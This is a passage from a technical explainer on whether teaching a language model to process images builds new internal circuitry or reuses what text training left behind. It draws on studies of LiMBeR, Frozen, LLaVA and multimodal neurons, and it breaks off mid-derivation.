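# Does teaching a language model to see build new circuitry inside it?

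## How does an image enter a language model, and what would count as new circuitry?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text. It can caption a photograph, answer questions about the scene or read out a road sign. According to *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026), most VLMs are built by late fusion, which starts with two separate networks, a language model trained only on text (the base model) and an image encoder trained on pictures. Engineers join the two with a small trained piece, the connector, and usually go on training the assembled model on images paired with text.

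Before the join, the language model had processed only text. Afterwards, it outputs "horse" when someone shows it a picture of a horse. Training on images may have built new machinery for this, or the model may already have had the machinery for horses and only needed a way for pictures to reach it. If the machinery is old, what researchers have learned about how text models recall facts or refuse requests should mostly apply to pictures too, but if it is new, they will have to study it from scratch.

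### From photograph to sequence

LiMBeR is the simplest VLM to follow step by step. Merullo, Castricato and colleagues built it in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022) to see how little training it takes to connect an image encoder to a language model. One version connects BEIT to GPT-J, a text-only language model with 6 billion parameters. BEIT is an image encoder that learned only from pictures, by predicting parts that had been masked out.

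Suppose the photograph shows a horse. BEIT cuts it into a 14 × 14 grid of square patches, 196 in all, and turns each patch into a vector $v_i$ of 1,024 numbers. GPT-J represents each word, or piece of a word, as a vector of 4,096 numbers, so the patch vectors do not fit yet. The connector makes them fit:

$$p_i = \mathrm{proj}(v_i)$$

In LiMBeR, proj is a single matrix (a linear projection) with about 4 million weights. Each resulting $p_i$ is an image token. The text gets its usual treatment: a tokeniser splits it up and a lookup table supplies an embedding $e_j$ for each piece. The model then receives one sequence, in the notation of Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*:

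$$x = [p_1, \dots, p_{196},\; e_1, \dots, e_T]$$

From here on, GPT-J processes the 196 image tokens as if they were words, with no separate channel for pictures. The tokens don't match any word in its vocabulary.

The training signal comes from captions. For a caption with words $y_1, y_2, \dots$ the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \text{image})$$

which is large whenever the model gives the real next word a low probability. If the caption is "a cowboy riding a horse" and the model, having reached "riding a", puts its money on "bicycle", gradient descent nudges the trainable weights until "horse" becomes likelier. Nothing in the loss specifies what an image token should look like. Any vector will do if the right words come out.

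The number of image tokens varies a good deal between models. LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied VLM, turns an image 336 pixels wide into 576 tokens, according to *Efficient Multi-modal Large Language Models via Visual Token Grouping* (2024). One of the earliest systems of this type used only two tokens for the whole image. LLaVA-1.5's connector is a small two-layer network, which *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) found to work better than the single matrix in the original LLaVA.

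### What happens to an image token inside

A transformer language model keeps a running vector at every position in the sequence, the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds something to it. Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, who studied the BEIT version of LiMBeR, write the update at position $i$ and layer $\ell$ as

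$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ comes from the layer's attention heads and $m$ from its MLP, a small feed-forward network. GPT-J has 28 layers, so the image token for a patch on the horse's neck starts out as $p_i$ and collects 28 rounds of additions. After the last round the model multiplies the stream by an output matrix, which yields a score (a logit) for every word in the vocabulary. Researchers sometimes apply that same matrix halfway up, to read an intermediate vector as words. This is the logit lens.

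Attention heads move information between positions. At the last word of the unfinished caption, a head computes how much to draw from each earlier position, then copies over a transformed version of the information there. Without attention heads, the patches that show the horse could not affect the caption.

MLP neurons, by contrast, work on one position at a time. Each has an input pattern and an output vector, both stored in the weights. When the residual stream matches the input pattern, the neuron's activation rises, and the neuron adds its output vector, multiplied by that activation, to the stream. Only the activation changes from one picture to the next. GPT-J has 16,384 of these neurons in every layer. Schwettmann and colleagues describe one, unit 2019 in layer 14, that activates on patches showing horses. When they multiply its output vector by the output matrix, it raises the scores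 of words such as "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden".

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them awkward units of study. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained to express a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is an SAE feature. One feature might be active on horse patches and on the word "horse", and inactive on nearly everything else. Features tend to be easier to interpret than neurons, but they depend on the dictionary as well as the model. If a horse feature appears in the VLM's dictionary but not in the base model's, the base model may lack it, or the base model's SAE may have missed it.

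### Finding the parts that matter

A neuron can be active without being useful to the model, so researchers intervene to test what it does. The crudest intervention is ablation, in which they replace the output of a component (an attention head or a single MLP neuron) and see what the model loses. For example, they might ablate unit 2019 and check whether "horse" becomes less likely in the caption. The replacement can be zero, the component's average output over many inputs, or its output on some other input, and the choice can change the result.

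Activation patching is more targeted. Researchers run the model on the photograph of the horse, then on a photograph of a cow. They then repeat the horse run, but replace the output of one head with its output from the cow run. If the answer shifts towards "cow", that head carries information that separates the two animals. The shift is usually measured by the logit difference, which is the score for "horse" minus the score for "cow". Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, point out that patching every component of a large model one by one is not feasible, so they estimate each effect by multiplying the change in a component's activation by the gradient of the logit difference, with the gradient averaged over five steps between the two inputs.

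With such scores in hand, a researcher can look for a circuit: a small set of components that suffices for most of the model's performance on one task. Nikankin and colleagues keep the highest-scoring components, ablate all the others with activations from a different prompt, and compute the circuit's faithfulness,

$$F = \frac{LD_{\text{circuit}} - LD_{\text{none}}}{LD_{\text{full}} - LD_{\text{none}}}$$

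Here $LD_{\text{full}}$ is the logit difference of the intact model, $LD_{\text{circuit}}$ the difference with only the circuit working normally, and $LD_{\text{none}}$ the difference with everything ablated. They accept the smallest circuit that scores above 80%. So which components count as the circuit depends on the task and the threshold, and components outside it may still contribute.

### Which weights can change

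Training can only build new machinery where it is allowed to alter weights, and VLMs differ widely on this.

The strictest approach freezes the language model, so none of its weights change. Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, trained an image encoder from scratch this way, using two image tokens and passing gradients back through an unchanged 7-billion-parameter model. Merullo and colleagues also froze the encoder, trained only the projection, and still got competitive captions. The approach has also been used with much larger models. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, trained a connector between a frozen encoder and GLM-5.2, a frozen language model with 743 billion parameters. The connector had about 50 million parameters, less than 0.01% of the total.

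More often, builders let the language model change. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, which was trained in two stages. Stage one trained only the projection, on 595,000 image–caption pairs. Stage two trained the projection and the language model together on 158,000 examples of conversations, descriptions and reasoning about images. The encoder stayed frozen in both stages. LLaVA is therefore a frozen-model VLM after stage one, but any weight in its language model may have changed by the end of stage two. Lee and colleagues write that most current VLMs update the encoder and the language model together.

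The word "frozen" can mislead when a model is trained with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weight matrices alone and trains low-rank additions to them. *OnceSelect* (2026) describes a LLaVA setup with these additions on every linear transformation in the attention and MLP modules. The original parameters are frozen, but the model computes with different matrices, so a LoRA model counts as tuned when we ask what is new. Conveniently, removing the additions restores the base language model exactly.

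A different design keeps image tokens out of the sequence. *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) inserts new cross-attention layers between the frozen layers of a text model. In these layers, the text positions supply the queries and 64 visual tokens supply the content. Each new layer's output passes through a gate, $\tanh(\alpha)$, with $\alpha$ set to zero at the start, so before training the system behaves exactly like the text model. Llama 3 uses the same type of layer after every fourth self-attention layer, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that these layers add about 100 billion parameters to the 405-billion-parameter model. Such a model contains new circuitry by design, but it is an open question whether the old layers do anything different with the new layers' output. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*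 (2025) compares Llama 3.2, which uses cross-attention, with LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3, which put image tokens in the prompt.

Finally, some developers train one model on text and images together from the start, an approach called early fusion or native multimodal training. They often drop the image encoder and feed in image patches through a single projection layer. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) compared 457 trained models and found no inherent advantage in late fusion over early fusion. All the weights can change during early-fusion training, but there is no earlier text-only model to compare them with, so the question of whether a circuit existed before the images has no answer.

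*Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) varied when images were added to training while keeping the amount of data fixed. Mixing images in from the start protected performance on text, while adding them late lowered the loss on captions, though that advantage shrank as models grew. In another experiment, models of about 300 million parameters with different amounts of prior text training were switched to image captions. Their caption-loss curves matched one another and that of a model trained from scratch. In the paper's fitted formula, a text token counted for about 1% of a caption token. If text training had left behind machinery that captions could use, one would expect the text-trained models to have a head start. But these were small models trained on short web captions, and the result can't show whether a larger model would have more machinery to reuse.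 A loss curve also averages over everything a model does, so it can't show which components were responsible.

### Reuse, retuning and construction

"New circuitry" can mean several things, and three words help to keep them apart.

Reuse means that unchanged components do their old job on new inputs. Unit 2019 would be an example if it had always written "horse" in response to text about horses and now also does so for horse patches. To count as reuse, a component must work in the VLM with its base weights and do the same job on text.

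Retuning means that training changes the strength or routing of existing components but not what they compute. For example, the horse neuron might fire more strongly, or a head that used to draw on nouns might now draw on image patches too. To show retuning, researchers would need to restore the base weights and see performance drop, then find the same computation, weaker or differently connected, in the base model.

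Construction means that training produces a computation that the base model's weights did not perform on any input. A plausible candidate would be a head that traces the outline of the horse by comparing each patch with the one directly above it, fourteen positions earlier in the sequence. Training on text alone is unlikely to produce such a head. As with retuning, restoring the base weights lowers performance, but a search of the base model does not find the computation.

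Construction is hard to prove because it requires that the base model not perform the computation on any input. No finite number of failed searches can establish this, since a single untested sentence on which the base model performs the computation would refute it. A claim of construction is therefore only as strong as the search for the computation in the base model, and a paper without such a search has not made the case.

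If the language model is frozen, image training doesn't change its weights, so it can't build new circuitry inside the model. GPT-J's unit 2019 would have responded the same way to those 196 vectors as soon as text training ended. When Schwettmann and colleagues write that multimodal neurons "emerge" in a text-only transformer, or when others say that such neurons develop, this can only mean that new input drives existing neurons. Anything that image training built is in the connector, or in the encoder if that was trained too.

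This does not show that the neurons are doing their old job. Image tokens are vectors that no text produced, and a fixed function can behave in unfamiliar ways on unfamiliar inputs. A neuron that writes "horse" for horse patches might, in text, respond mainly to betting odds. The neuron would be unchanged but have a new role, which is neither construction nor quite reuse. So the second half of the reuse test, the check on text, is necessary even for a frozen model.

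### Comparing a tuned model with its base

For a tuned model, the decisive evidence comes from comparing it with its base. Researchers can restore the base weights of a single component and see whether the VLM can still name the horse. They can also run both models on the same input and patch activations from one into the other.

The best worked example of this second method involves no images. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) compared the text model Llama-7B with three models fine-tuned from it. Vicuna-7B was trained further on user conversations, while Goat-7B and FLoat-7B were trained further on arithmetic, Goat with LoRA and FLoat without. The models had to keep track of objects in seven boxes. A prompt states that the apple is in box F, the computer in box Q and so on, then breaks off after "Box F contains the". Llama-7B got 66% right,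 and the arithmetic models got 82% although neither had been trained on the box task.

To find the source of the improvement, Prakash and colleagues first identified a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that reproduces the model's full 66% accuracy. Some of its heads read the structure of the sentence, some detect the *position* of the right object and pass it along, and others, called value fetchers, use that position to retrieve the object. They then tested the same 72 heads in the model's descendants, with all other heads ablated. The circuit kept 97% of Vicuna's accuracy, 89% of Goat's and 88% of FLoat's, while random circuits of the same size scored about zero. Each group of heads still did the same job. A new search in the two arithmetic models found larger circuits of about 175 heads, which roughly contained the original 72.

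Prakash and colleagues then gave the same prompt to Llama-7B and a version of it fine-tuned on arithmetic, and copied the value fetchers' outputs from the tuned model into Llama-7B. This alone raised Llama-7B's accuracy to the tuned model's. They conclude that fine-tuning enhances an existing mechanism rather than replacing it, which is retuning in the terms above.

The conclusion is persuasive within its limits, but the method has gaps that matter more when a model also takes images. The analysis covers attention heads and leaves every MLP layer running, so it would have missed a new computation in an MLP. When the 72 heads run in Goat, they use Goat's weights, so the result shows that the circuit is in the same place, but its weights may have changed. A value fetcher's output also depends on everything upstream of it. Patching that output shows where the improvement is available, but the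 weight changes that produced it may be elsewhere. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the improvement comes from both extra heads and better encoding in the shared ones.

The hundred or so extra heads are the hardest part to classify. They do the same kind of work as the original groups, but they may not have done it in Llama-7B. If they didn't, these heads have taken on a new role in an old mechanism, which is retuning if one counts mechanisms and construction if one counts heads. The evidence also comes from a single text task, and Prakash and colleagues do not claim that the pattern is typical.

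The method is harder to apply to images because a base model has no image input. It can be given the VLM's image tokens, but if the connector trained alongside a changing language model, its vectors may suit only the changed version. The base model would then fail for a reason unrelated to missing circuitry. The end of LLaVA's first stage is a fairer starting point because the connector has learned to work with the base weights. Restoring weights has a similar weakness. A restored component may fail only because the components around it have changed, or it may seem dispensable because another component compensates for it.

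### Why two circuits in one model do not make either of them new

Nikankin and colleagues looked for the circuits that three VLMs use for the same task in pictures and in text, and found that the image and text circuits shared only 18% of their components on average. This low overlap doesn't show that image training built the image circuit.

If the same analysis were run on a frozen VLM, it might find that the circuit that names the animal in the photograph shares no components with the circuit that names it from a written description. Both circuits would still consist entirely of weights set before the model was given any images. The base model could already have had two circuits for producing "horse", one for passages that use the word and one for passages that describe a large animal with a mane and a saddle, and the image tokens might engage the second. A tuned model could contain the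 same two circuits. Comparing circuits within one VLM can therefore show whether they are separate now, but not when they became separate.

High overlap would not prove reuse either, because training may have rewritten the shared components. Conversely, separate components may perform the same computation, since Nikankin and colleagues found that the parts of the two circuits that process the question could be swapped with little loss. The language model in Gemma-3, one of their three models, saw images from the start of its training, so it has no text-only base for comparison.

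| Evidence | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| A VLM with a frozen language model performs a visual task | The old language weights suffice, given this encoder and connector | That the components do the job they do on text |
| Loss curves after different amounts of text training | How far text training helps with captions | Which components do the work |
| A neuron or SAE feature responds to both horse patches and the word "horse" | One unit serves both kinds of input | That the unit matters for the output; in a tuned model, that it is old |
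| The logit lens reads an image token as "horse" | The information is there in word-like form | That the model uses it, or that training put it there |
| Ablation or patching within one VLM | The component matters for the task | Whether the component predates the images |
| Overlap of image and text circuits in one VLM | How far the two tasks share components | Whether either circuit is new |
| SAE features before and after image training | Candidates for what training changed | That a missing feature was absent from the base model and not just from its dictionary |
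| Restoring base weights, or patching between base and tuned model | Whether the changes to a component matter | That no input to the base model ever triggered the same computation |

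## How much can a language model do with images when none of its weights change?

Tsimpoukelli and colleagues trained Frozen, their 2021 system, on about three million captioned web images, changing only its image encoder. They then tested it on VQAv2, a standard benchmark of questions about photographs, though it had not been trained to answer such questions. Frozen got 29.5% right with no worked examples in the prompt and 38.2% with four. Oscar, a system trained on the benchmark itself, got 73.8%.

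Even these modest scores overstate how much Frozen gets from the images, because a language model can guess many answers without a picture, such as the color of a banana. To measure the effect of guessing, Tsimpoukelli and colleagues trained a blind copy with every image blacked out. It scored 26.2% without examples and 33.3% with them, so the images added about three points in the first case and five in the second.

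When the researchers also let the language model's weights change, the scores fell to 24.0% and 29.2%, below those of the blind copy. They thought that tuning on only three million captions, far less data than the text the model had already learned from, made it generalise worse.

Frozen must draw on knowledge from text to answer some questions about pictures. Its caption dataset replaces people's names with general words such as "person", yet when shown a picture of an aeroplane and asked who invented it, Frozen can name the Wright brothers. That example is hand-picked, and the team needed about five random seeds to get good examples. On OKVQA, a benchmark whose questions require outside knowledge, Frozen scored 12.6% with four examples, while a version built on a smaller, 400-million-parameter language model scored 6.6%.

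Frozen could also learn new words, but only barely. After seeing five pictures each of two kinds of thing, labelled "dax" and "blicket", it named a new picture correctly 58.9% of the time, while guessing between the two names would get 50%. With five kinds of thing, it did no better than chance.

### One matrix into GPT-J

Frozen trained its image encoder through the language model, so the encoder could learn whatever kind of vision suited that model. In LiMBeR, Merullo and colleagues ruled this out by freezing the encoder as well. They trained only a single matrix connecting the encoder to GPT-J, using the same three million captions for 15,000 steps of 2,048 examples, or about ten passes over the data.

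The researchers chose three encoders that differ in how much language went into their training. CLIP learned to match images with captions. NF-ResNet50 learned to sort images into named categories, so the only language in its training was the labels. BEIT's training included no language. As controls, they used encoders with random weights, an NF-ResNet50 that they kept training along with the projection, a BEIT with extra training in image classification, and a blind GPT-J that received only the questions.

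They mainly compare with MAGMA, which connects the same CLIP encoder to GPT-J but also trains the encoder and a set of adapters, small extra modules inside GPT-J's attention blocks. They trained their own copy of MAGMA with the same basic settings. The caption score below, CIDEr-D, is higher when a caption shares more informative words with captions that people wrote for the same picture.

| System | What training changed | COCO captions (CIDEr-D) | VQAv2 with four examples (%) |
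|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Projection | 54.9 | 40.3 |
| BEIT with classification training | Projection | 51.0 | – |
| MAGMA (Merullo and colleagues' copy) | Projection, encoder, adapters in GPT-J | 47.5 | 41.5 |
| NF-ResNet50 | Projection | 36.2 | 39.2 |
| NF-ResNet50, tuned | Projection, encoder | 35.3 | 39.2 |
| BEIT | Projection | 22.3 | 31.7 |
| NF-ResNet50 with random weights | Projection | 4.8 | 37.4 |
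| Blind GPT-J | – | – | 37.0 |

On captions, the frozen CLIP version beats both the MAGMA copy and the MAGMA that its developers released (52.1). Tuning NF-ResNet50 brought no improvement. The projection can't produce a description from a random encoder's output, so the captions depend on what the encoder has already extracted. MAGMA changes the encoder and the language side together, so in the MAGMA comparison a loss from one could hide a gain from the other.

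Question answering looks much worse. CLIP beats the blind model by only three points, and an encoder with random weights does about as well as no encoder. But the results differ sharply by question type when Merullo and colleagues break the scores down by the opening words of the question. On questions that begin "what animal is", the CLIP version gets 63.6% and the blind model 10.2%. On "what room is", it is 65.9% against 15%. On "how many", the CLIP version gets 23.3% and the blind model 33.6%. So GPT-J with its original weights names things in pictures quite well but counts them worse than it does without the image. The MAGMA copy, with its adapters, gets 32% on counting, which is better than the CLIP version but still no better than the blind model.

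### Why BEIT mistakes a squirrel for a rabbit

BEIT does worst of the trained encoders, but when its captions name the wrong animal, they tend to name a similar one. Merullo and colleagues captioned photographs from a set of 37,000 that covers 50 kinds of animal, and counted a caption as correct if it named the right animal. Captions were correct 59% of the time with CLIP, 43% with NF-ResNet50, 13% with BEIT and 0.4% with a random encoder. The dataset also lists 85 properties, such as claws, stripes and jungle. The animal that BEIT captions most often name in place of the true one shares 62% of these properties with it on average, compared with 59% for CLIP.

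BEIT's training explains this fairly well. BEIT learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures, which requires predicting what fur looks like beside grass but hardly depends on whether the fur belongs to a squirrel or a rabbit. CLIP's training on captions and NF-ResNet50's training on labels penalized confusing the two animals. To check whether BEIT had encoded the exact category in a form that the projection failed to carry over, Merullo and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers directly on the encoders' outputs. BEIT typically did worse than the other encoders on this test too.

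They also report that when a model names the wrong animal, that animal is close to the right one in WordNet, a dictionary arranged as a tree of categories. This is weaker evidence than the shared properties, because BEIT's mistakes average 0.8 on this measure and the random baseline in their per-animal results is already between 0.7 and 0.8.

BEIT with classification training gets a caption score of 51.0, while the original BEIT gets 22.3. Both feed the same unchanged GPT-J through a projection of the same size, so GPT-J already had what it needed to write the better captions. A frozen VLM may therefore fail at a visual task because its encoder is poor, even if its language model is adequate.

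### Does a linear map show that the two models share concepts?

Merullo and colleagues conclude more broadly that language models and vision models learn similar conceptual spaces. They reason that a single matrix is too simple to perform a complex translation, so if it can turn image vectors into something GPT-J can use, the two models must already have arranged their concepts in much the same way.

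A matrix is less restricted than that suggests. BEIT's vectors have 1,024 entries. Take up to 1,024 linearly independent image vectors $v_1, \dots, v_m$, and choose any target vectors $t_1, \dots, t_m$ in GPT-J's input space. There is always a matrix $W$ with

$$W v_k = t_k \quad \text{for every } k.$$

The projection's target vectors can be anywhere in GPT-J's input space. The vector for "horse" could land next to the one for "bus" and far from the one for "pony", however BEIT arranges them. Training would still find workable targets, because its gradients pass through GPT-J and move the projection toward any vector that makes the right word more likely. In the extreme case, the projection is a lookup table. This requires the encoder to separate horses from buses and the language model to have *some* input that leads to the word "horse", but the two models don't have to represent the relationship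 between horses and ponies in the same way.

A lookup table alone probably doesn't explain LiMBeR's success, because captions mention far more than a thousand things and the same matrix has to work for patches that vary continuously. That success is therefore some evidence of shared structure, but it doesn't show how much is shared. The squirrel and rabbit example doesn't show this either. If BEIT gives the two animals nearly the same vector, any linear map of moderate size will send them to nearly the same place, whether or not it acts as a lookup table.

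Merullo and colleagues also tried to measure the similarity directly. Using images and captions for ten animals, they computed how similar each pair of animals is inside the encoder and inside GPT-J, then correlated the two sets of numbers. For GPT-J the correlations were very low. The researchers don't treat this as decisive, because the measure also doesn't match which encoders work well with GPT-J. The low correlations still count somewhat against the claim of shared concepts.

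The encoders are hard to compare because they supply different numbers of image tokens. BEIT supplies 196, CLIP 144 and NF-ResNet50 only two, and Merullo and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to control for this. Token count may account for part of CLIP's lead over NF-ResNet50, but it can't explain all the differences, since NF-ResNet50 beats BEIT with about a hundredth of the tokens. The later *SAVERA* (2026) has the same problem, as it compares several connectors between a frozen encoder and a frozen language model using from 32 to 576 tokens.

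Captions can also benefit from what Merullo and colleagues call "LM runoff". Once GPT-J has written "the beach", it may continue with "building a sandcastle" because beaches and sandcastles often appear together in text. If the picture contains a sandcastle, the caption gets credit for a detail the image tokens never conveyed. The researchers think the effect is small, and the low scores with random encoders suggest that these associations alone don't produce good captions. But the associations may still fill in details once the main subject is right.

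*LeVLJEPA* (2026) complicates the idea that encoders closer to language work better. It connects three encoders to frozen language models through a small trained network. One measure of an encoder's closeness to language is zero-shot classification, which gives an image the label whose text vector is nearest to the image's vector. SigLIP did best of the three on that test and worst as a front end for the language models, while LeVLJEPA did the reverse. The order was the same with Llama-1B and Qwen-1.5B. All three encoders had learned from text in some form, so this doesn't contradict the BEIT result, but it does suggest that good alignment with one text encoder is a poor predictor of how well a different language model can use the vectors.

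A better test of shared concepts would fit the projection on captions that never mention a category such as vehicles, then test it on an image of a bus. If the projection works as a lookup table, it would have no entry for the bus, but if it relies on a shared arrangement of concepts, it should put the bus roughly in the right place.

### Does the connector or the language model recognise the image?

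LiMBeR also leaves open where recognition happens. Verma, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Projection in Multimodal LLMs Doesn't Really Project Visual Attributes*, tested this on specialised images that LLaVA-1.5 handles badly, such as photographs of diseased leaves and skin. They gave the model a shuffled list of classes and asked it to choose one. Then they trained it for one epoch on each dataset, once changing only the connector (about 20 million parameters) and once changing both the connector and the 7-billion-parameter language model.

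They also tested what the image tokens contained before and after by training a probe, a separate small network that classifies the image from the tokens alone. All scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1.

| Task (images, classes) | LLaVA-1.5 as released | Connector tuned | Connector and language model tuned | Probe score in the same three cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
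| Leaf diseases (2,598, 17) | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.57, 0.41, 0.53 |
| Textures (5,640, 47) | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.64, 0.47, 0.62 |
| Skin diseases (19,561, 23) | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.31, 0.22, 0.25 |
| Crisis photographs (10,461, 4) | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.75, 0.60, 0.72 |

Each time, the model improves while the probe gets worse. Verma and colleagues conclude that the language model identifies the relevant attributes, even when its weights are frozen, and that the connector merely adapts to use what the language model has already learned.

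Part of this result was inevitable because the connector receives the output of a frozen encoder. It can lose or rearrange information about the picture, but it can't add any. LLaVA already had the information it needed at the start but couldn't use it. On leaf diseases, the probe scored 0.57, while LLaVA itself scored 0.11 with the same tokens.

The drop in the probe's score is evidence against one rival explanation, that the connector learns to classify the leaf itself and passes the answer to the language model. If the tokens contained the answer in plain form, the probe should have classified them easily. But the probe must miss some of the information in the tokens, because on skin diseases it scores only 0.22 with the same tokens that the model with the tuned connector uses to score 0.29. Tuning may have made the tokens harder for this particular probe to classify without removing much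 information from them.

A more basic limit for the question of new circuitry is that LLaVA-1.5's language model had already been trained on images before Verma and colleagues froze it. Their result shows where recognition happens in a VLM, but not whether the text-only base model could have done the same.

### What freezing costs

The same experiment compares frozen and unfrozen language weights, using the same starting model and the same data. Unfreezing the language model raises the F1 score by between 0.17 and 0.38. This is a large gain, and the opposite of the result in Frozen, where tuning the language model made performance worse.

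The two results are consistent because the teams tested different things. Verma and colleagues trained a model to classify skin diseases and tested it on the same task. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues trained a model on captions, then tested it by asking questions. Tuning helps a model fit the task it is trained on, but can damage abilities that the task doesn't exercise.

More recent comparisons fall on both sides:

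- *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) starts from a finished VLM that had just been through reinforcement learning on mathematics and scored 74.5% on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images. Further training on general knowledge raised the score to 76.0% when only the connector changed. It lowered the score to 73.2% when the language model changed as well, and to 69.7% when the encoder did too. The developers think the extra changes disrupted the reasoning that reinforcement learning had instilled.
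- *Mellow* (2025), on a small language model that takes audio, reports that tuning the language model consistently beat freezing it. The frozen versions were close to random on reasoning tasks.

The Skywork comparison is the more relevant of the two, but it comes from a developer's own report, uses one benchmark and starts from a language model that had already adapted to images. It is useful for judging the risk of overwriting a good vision-language model, but provides very little evidence about what a text-only model lacks.

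Krojer and colleagues tested language models whose weights really were unchanged. They trained nine connectors, one for each pairing of three base models with three image encoders, and had GPT-4o rate captions of 300 images from 1 to 10. The frozen models averaged 6.0. Those paired with CLIP or SigLIP averaged 6.8, while those paired with DINOv2, an encoder trained without text, averaged only 4.4. This is the same pattern seen with BEIT, now in newer models. Qwen2-VL-7B, a VLM whose developers tuned the language model, scored 8.5.

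The difference doesn't measure the effect of freezing alone, because Qwen2-VL also trained on far more data. The connectors trained for 12,000 steps of eight examples each, or 96,000 examples in all. Qwen2-VL trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, in several stages and on many kinds of data. Qwen2-7B with CLIP is the closest to a fair comparison, since Qwen2-VL was built from the same language model. It scores 7.1, and the remaining gap of 1.4 points reflects the combined effect of tuning, more data and better image processing.

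*Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile and colleagues, 2026) repeated the second stage of LLaVA's training but let only some of the language model's layers change. Tuning only layers 6 to 16 of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA gave 98.9% of the performance of full tuning, averaged over all the paper's tasks, while tuning only the other layers gave 93.7%. For LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B, a newer model, the middle layers gave 100.4% and the rest 98.0%.

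About two-thirds of LLaVA's layers can keep their base weights with almost no loss in performance. But both versions tune part of the language model, so without a score for training the connector alone, we can't tell whether 93.7% is impressive or roughly what a fully frozen model would get. Palacios and colleagues had the data and training pipeline to make the comparison this question needs, training once with the base model frozen and once with it free to change.

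Even that comparison would be hard to interpret. If the frozen model lost by ten points, the language model might lack some visual computation, or the connector might be too weak to put the image into a form that existing computations can use. *Mellow* recommends a larger connector when the language model has to stay frozen, which makes sense only if the connector is part of the problem. Better input can help even when the language model doesn't change. In Frozen, adding questions from VQAv2 to the encoder's training raised the score without examples from 29.5% to 48.4%. Part of that gain came from learning how answers usually look, since a blind version of the same system scored 39.1%, but seeing the image now added nine points, up from three.

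### Freezing the old layers and adding new ones

Developers who want to keep a language model intact without sacrificing performance can add new layers around it. Flamingo and Llama 3's vision models add cross-attention layers. *X-Fusion* (2025) goes further and adds a second tower of layers for images alongside a frozen language model. Its 8-billion-parameter version captions and generates images about as well as comparable systems and keeps the language model's original ability with text.

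Models that add large new layers to a frozen language model are a poor guide to what the original weights can do with images. The layers added to the largest Llama 3 have about 2,000 times as many parameters as the connector that Lee and colleagues trained for GLM-5.2. Layers that large could do most of the visual processing, leaving the language model only to correct the grammar of the output.

Where the new parts sit also affects what reuse of the old layers would look like. In Flamingo, the old layers process only text positions, after a new layer has added image information to them. If the logit lens already decodes the added vector as "horse", the new layer did the recognising. If "horse" appears only after a few of the old MLP layers have run, the frozen weights helped produce it. LiMBeR's only new part comes before the first layer, so LiMBeR is the easier model in which to look for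 old neurons that turn image input into words.

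## Which neurons turn image input into words, and were they there before?

LiMBeR's projection supplies GPT-J with 196 vectors that don't decode into words by themselves, yet the model writes "horse" in its caption. Everything between the projection and the caption is GPT-J's original weights. Schwettmann and colleagues searched those weights for the MLP neurons that convert the vectors into words, which they call multimodal neurons. GPT-J has 458,752 MLP neurons, so they needed a way to rank them that took little compute.

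### Scoring every neuron at once

GPT-J first captions the image, choosing the likeliest word at every step. Schwettmann and colleagues take the first noun in the caption, $c$, and score neuron $k$ at image patch $p$:

$$g_{k,c} = Z^k_p \cdot \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial Z^k_p}$$

Here $Z^k_p$ is the neuron's value at that patch, just before the activation function, and $y_c$ is the logit of the noun. The derivative measures how fast the logit changes as the neuron's value changes. Multiplying it by the value gives an estimate of how far the logit would fall if the value dropped to zero:

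$$y_c(Z) - y_c(0) \approx Z \cdot \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial Z}$$

The score can therefore be used in place of ablation, much as Nikankin and colleagues use gradient estimates in place of patching. A single backward pass computes the score for every neuron.

The shortcut assumes that the logit falls linearly as the neuron's value shrinks, which is only roughly true in a transformer. It can also miss redundant neurons. If two neurons supply the same information and either one is enough, a small change in one hardly moves the logit, so both score low.

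Even the top scores are small. The highest in the printed examples is 0.0214, for a neuron whose output vector decodes to "animals", "embryos" and "kittens". If the logit actually fell by that much, the word would become about 2% less likely, too small a change for any single neuron to determine the caption.

The scored neurons act at the image patches, and attention heads in later layers have to carry the result to the position where the model writes the caption. Few layers remain for this after neurons near the end of the network, which may be one reason most of the highest-scoring neurons are in layers 5 to 10. Schwettmann and colleagues relate the pattern to previous evidence that MLPs in text models contribute stored knowledge in the earlier layers, and both explanations could be right.

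### Reading the horse neuron's output weights

Schwettmann and colleagues apply the output matrix directly to a neuron's output vector to get the neuron's ten most likely words. For the horse neuron (unit 2019 in layer 14), these include "horses" and "ponies". This method ignores any changes the later layers make to the vector, so it gives only a rough idea of the neuron's effect.

The calculation uses GPT-J's weights and no image, so anyone could have produced the same list before LiMBeR existed. The part of the neuron that writes horse words therefore comes from the base model.

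The way neural networks learn also suggests that some text about horses used to activate the neuron. Write $w_k$ for its output vector, $A^k_i$ for its activation at position $i$ and $m_i$ for the output of the whole MLP there. The gradient that trains the output vector is

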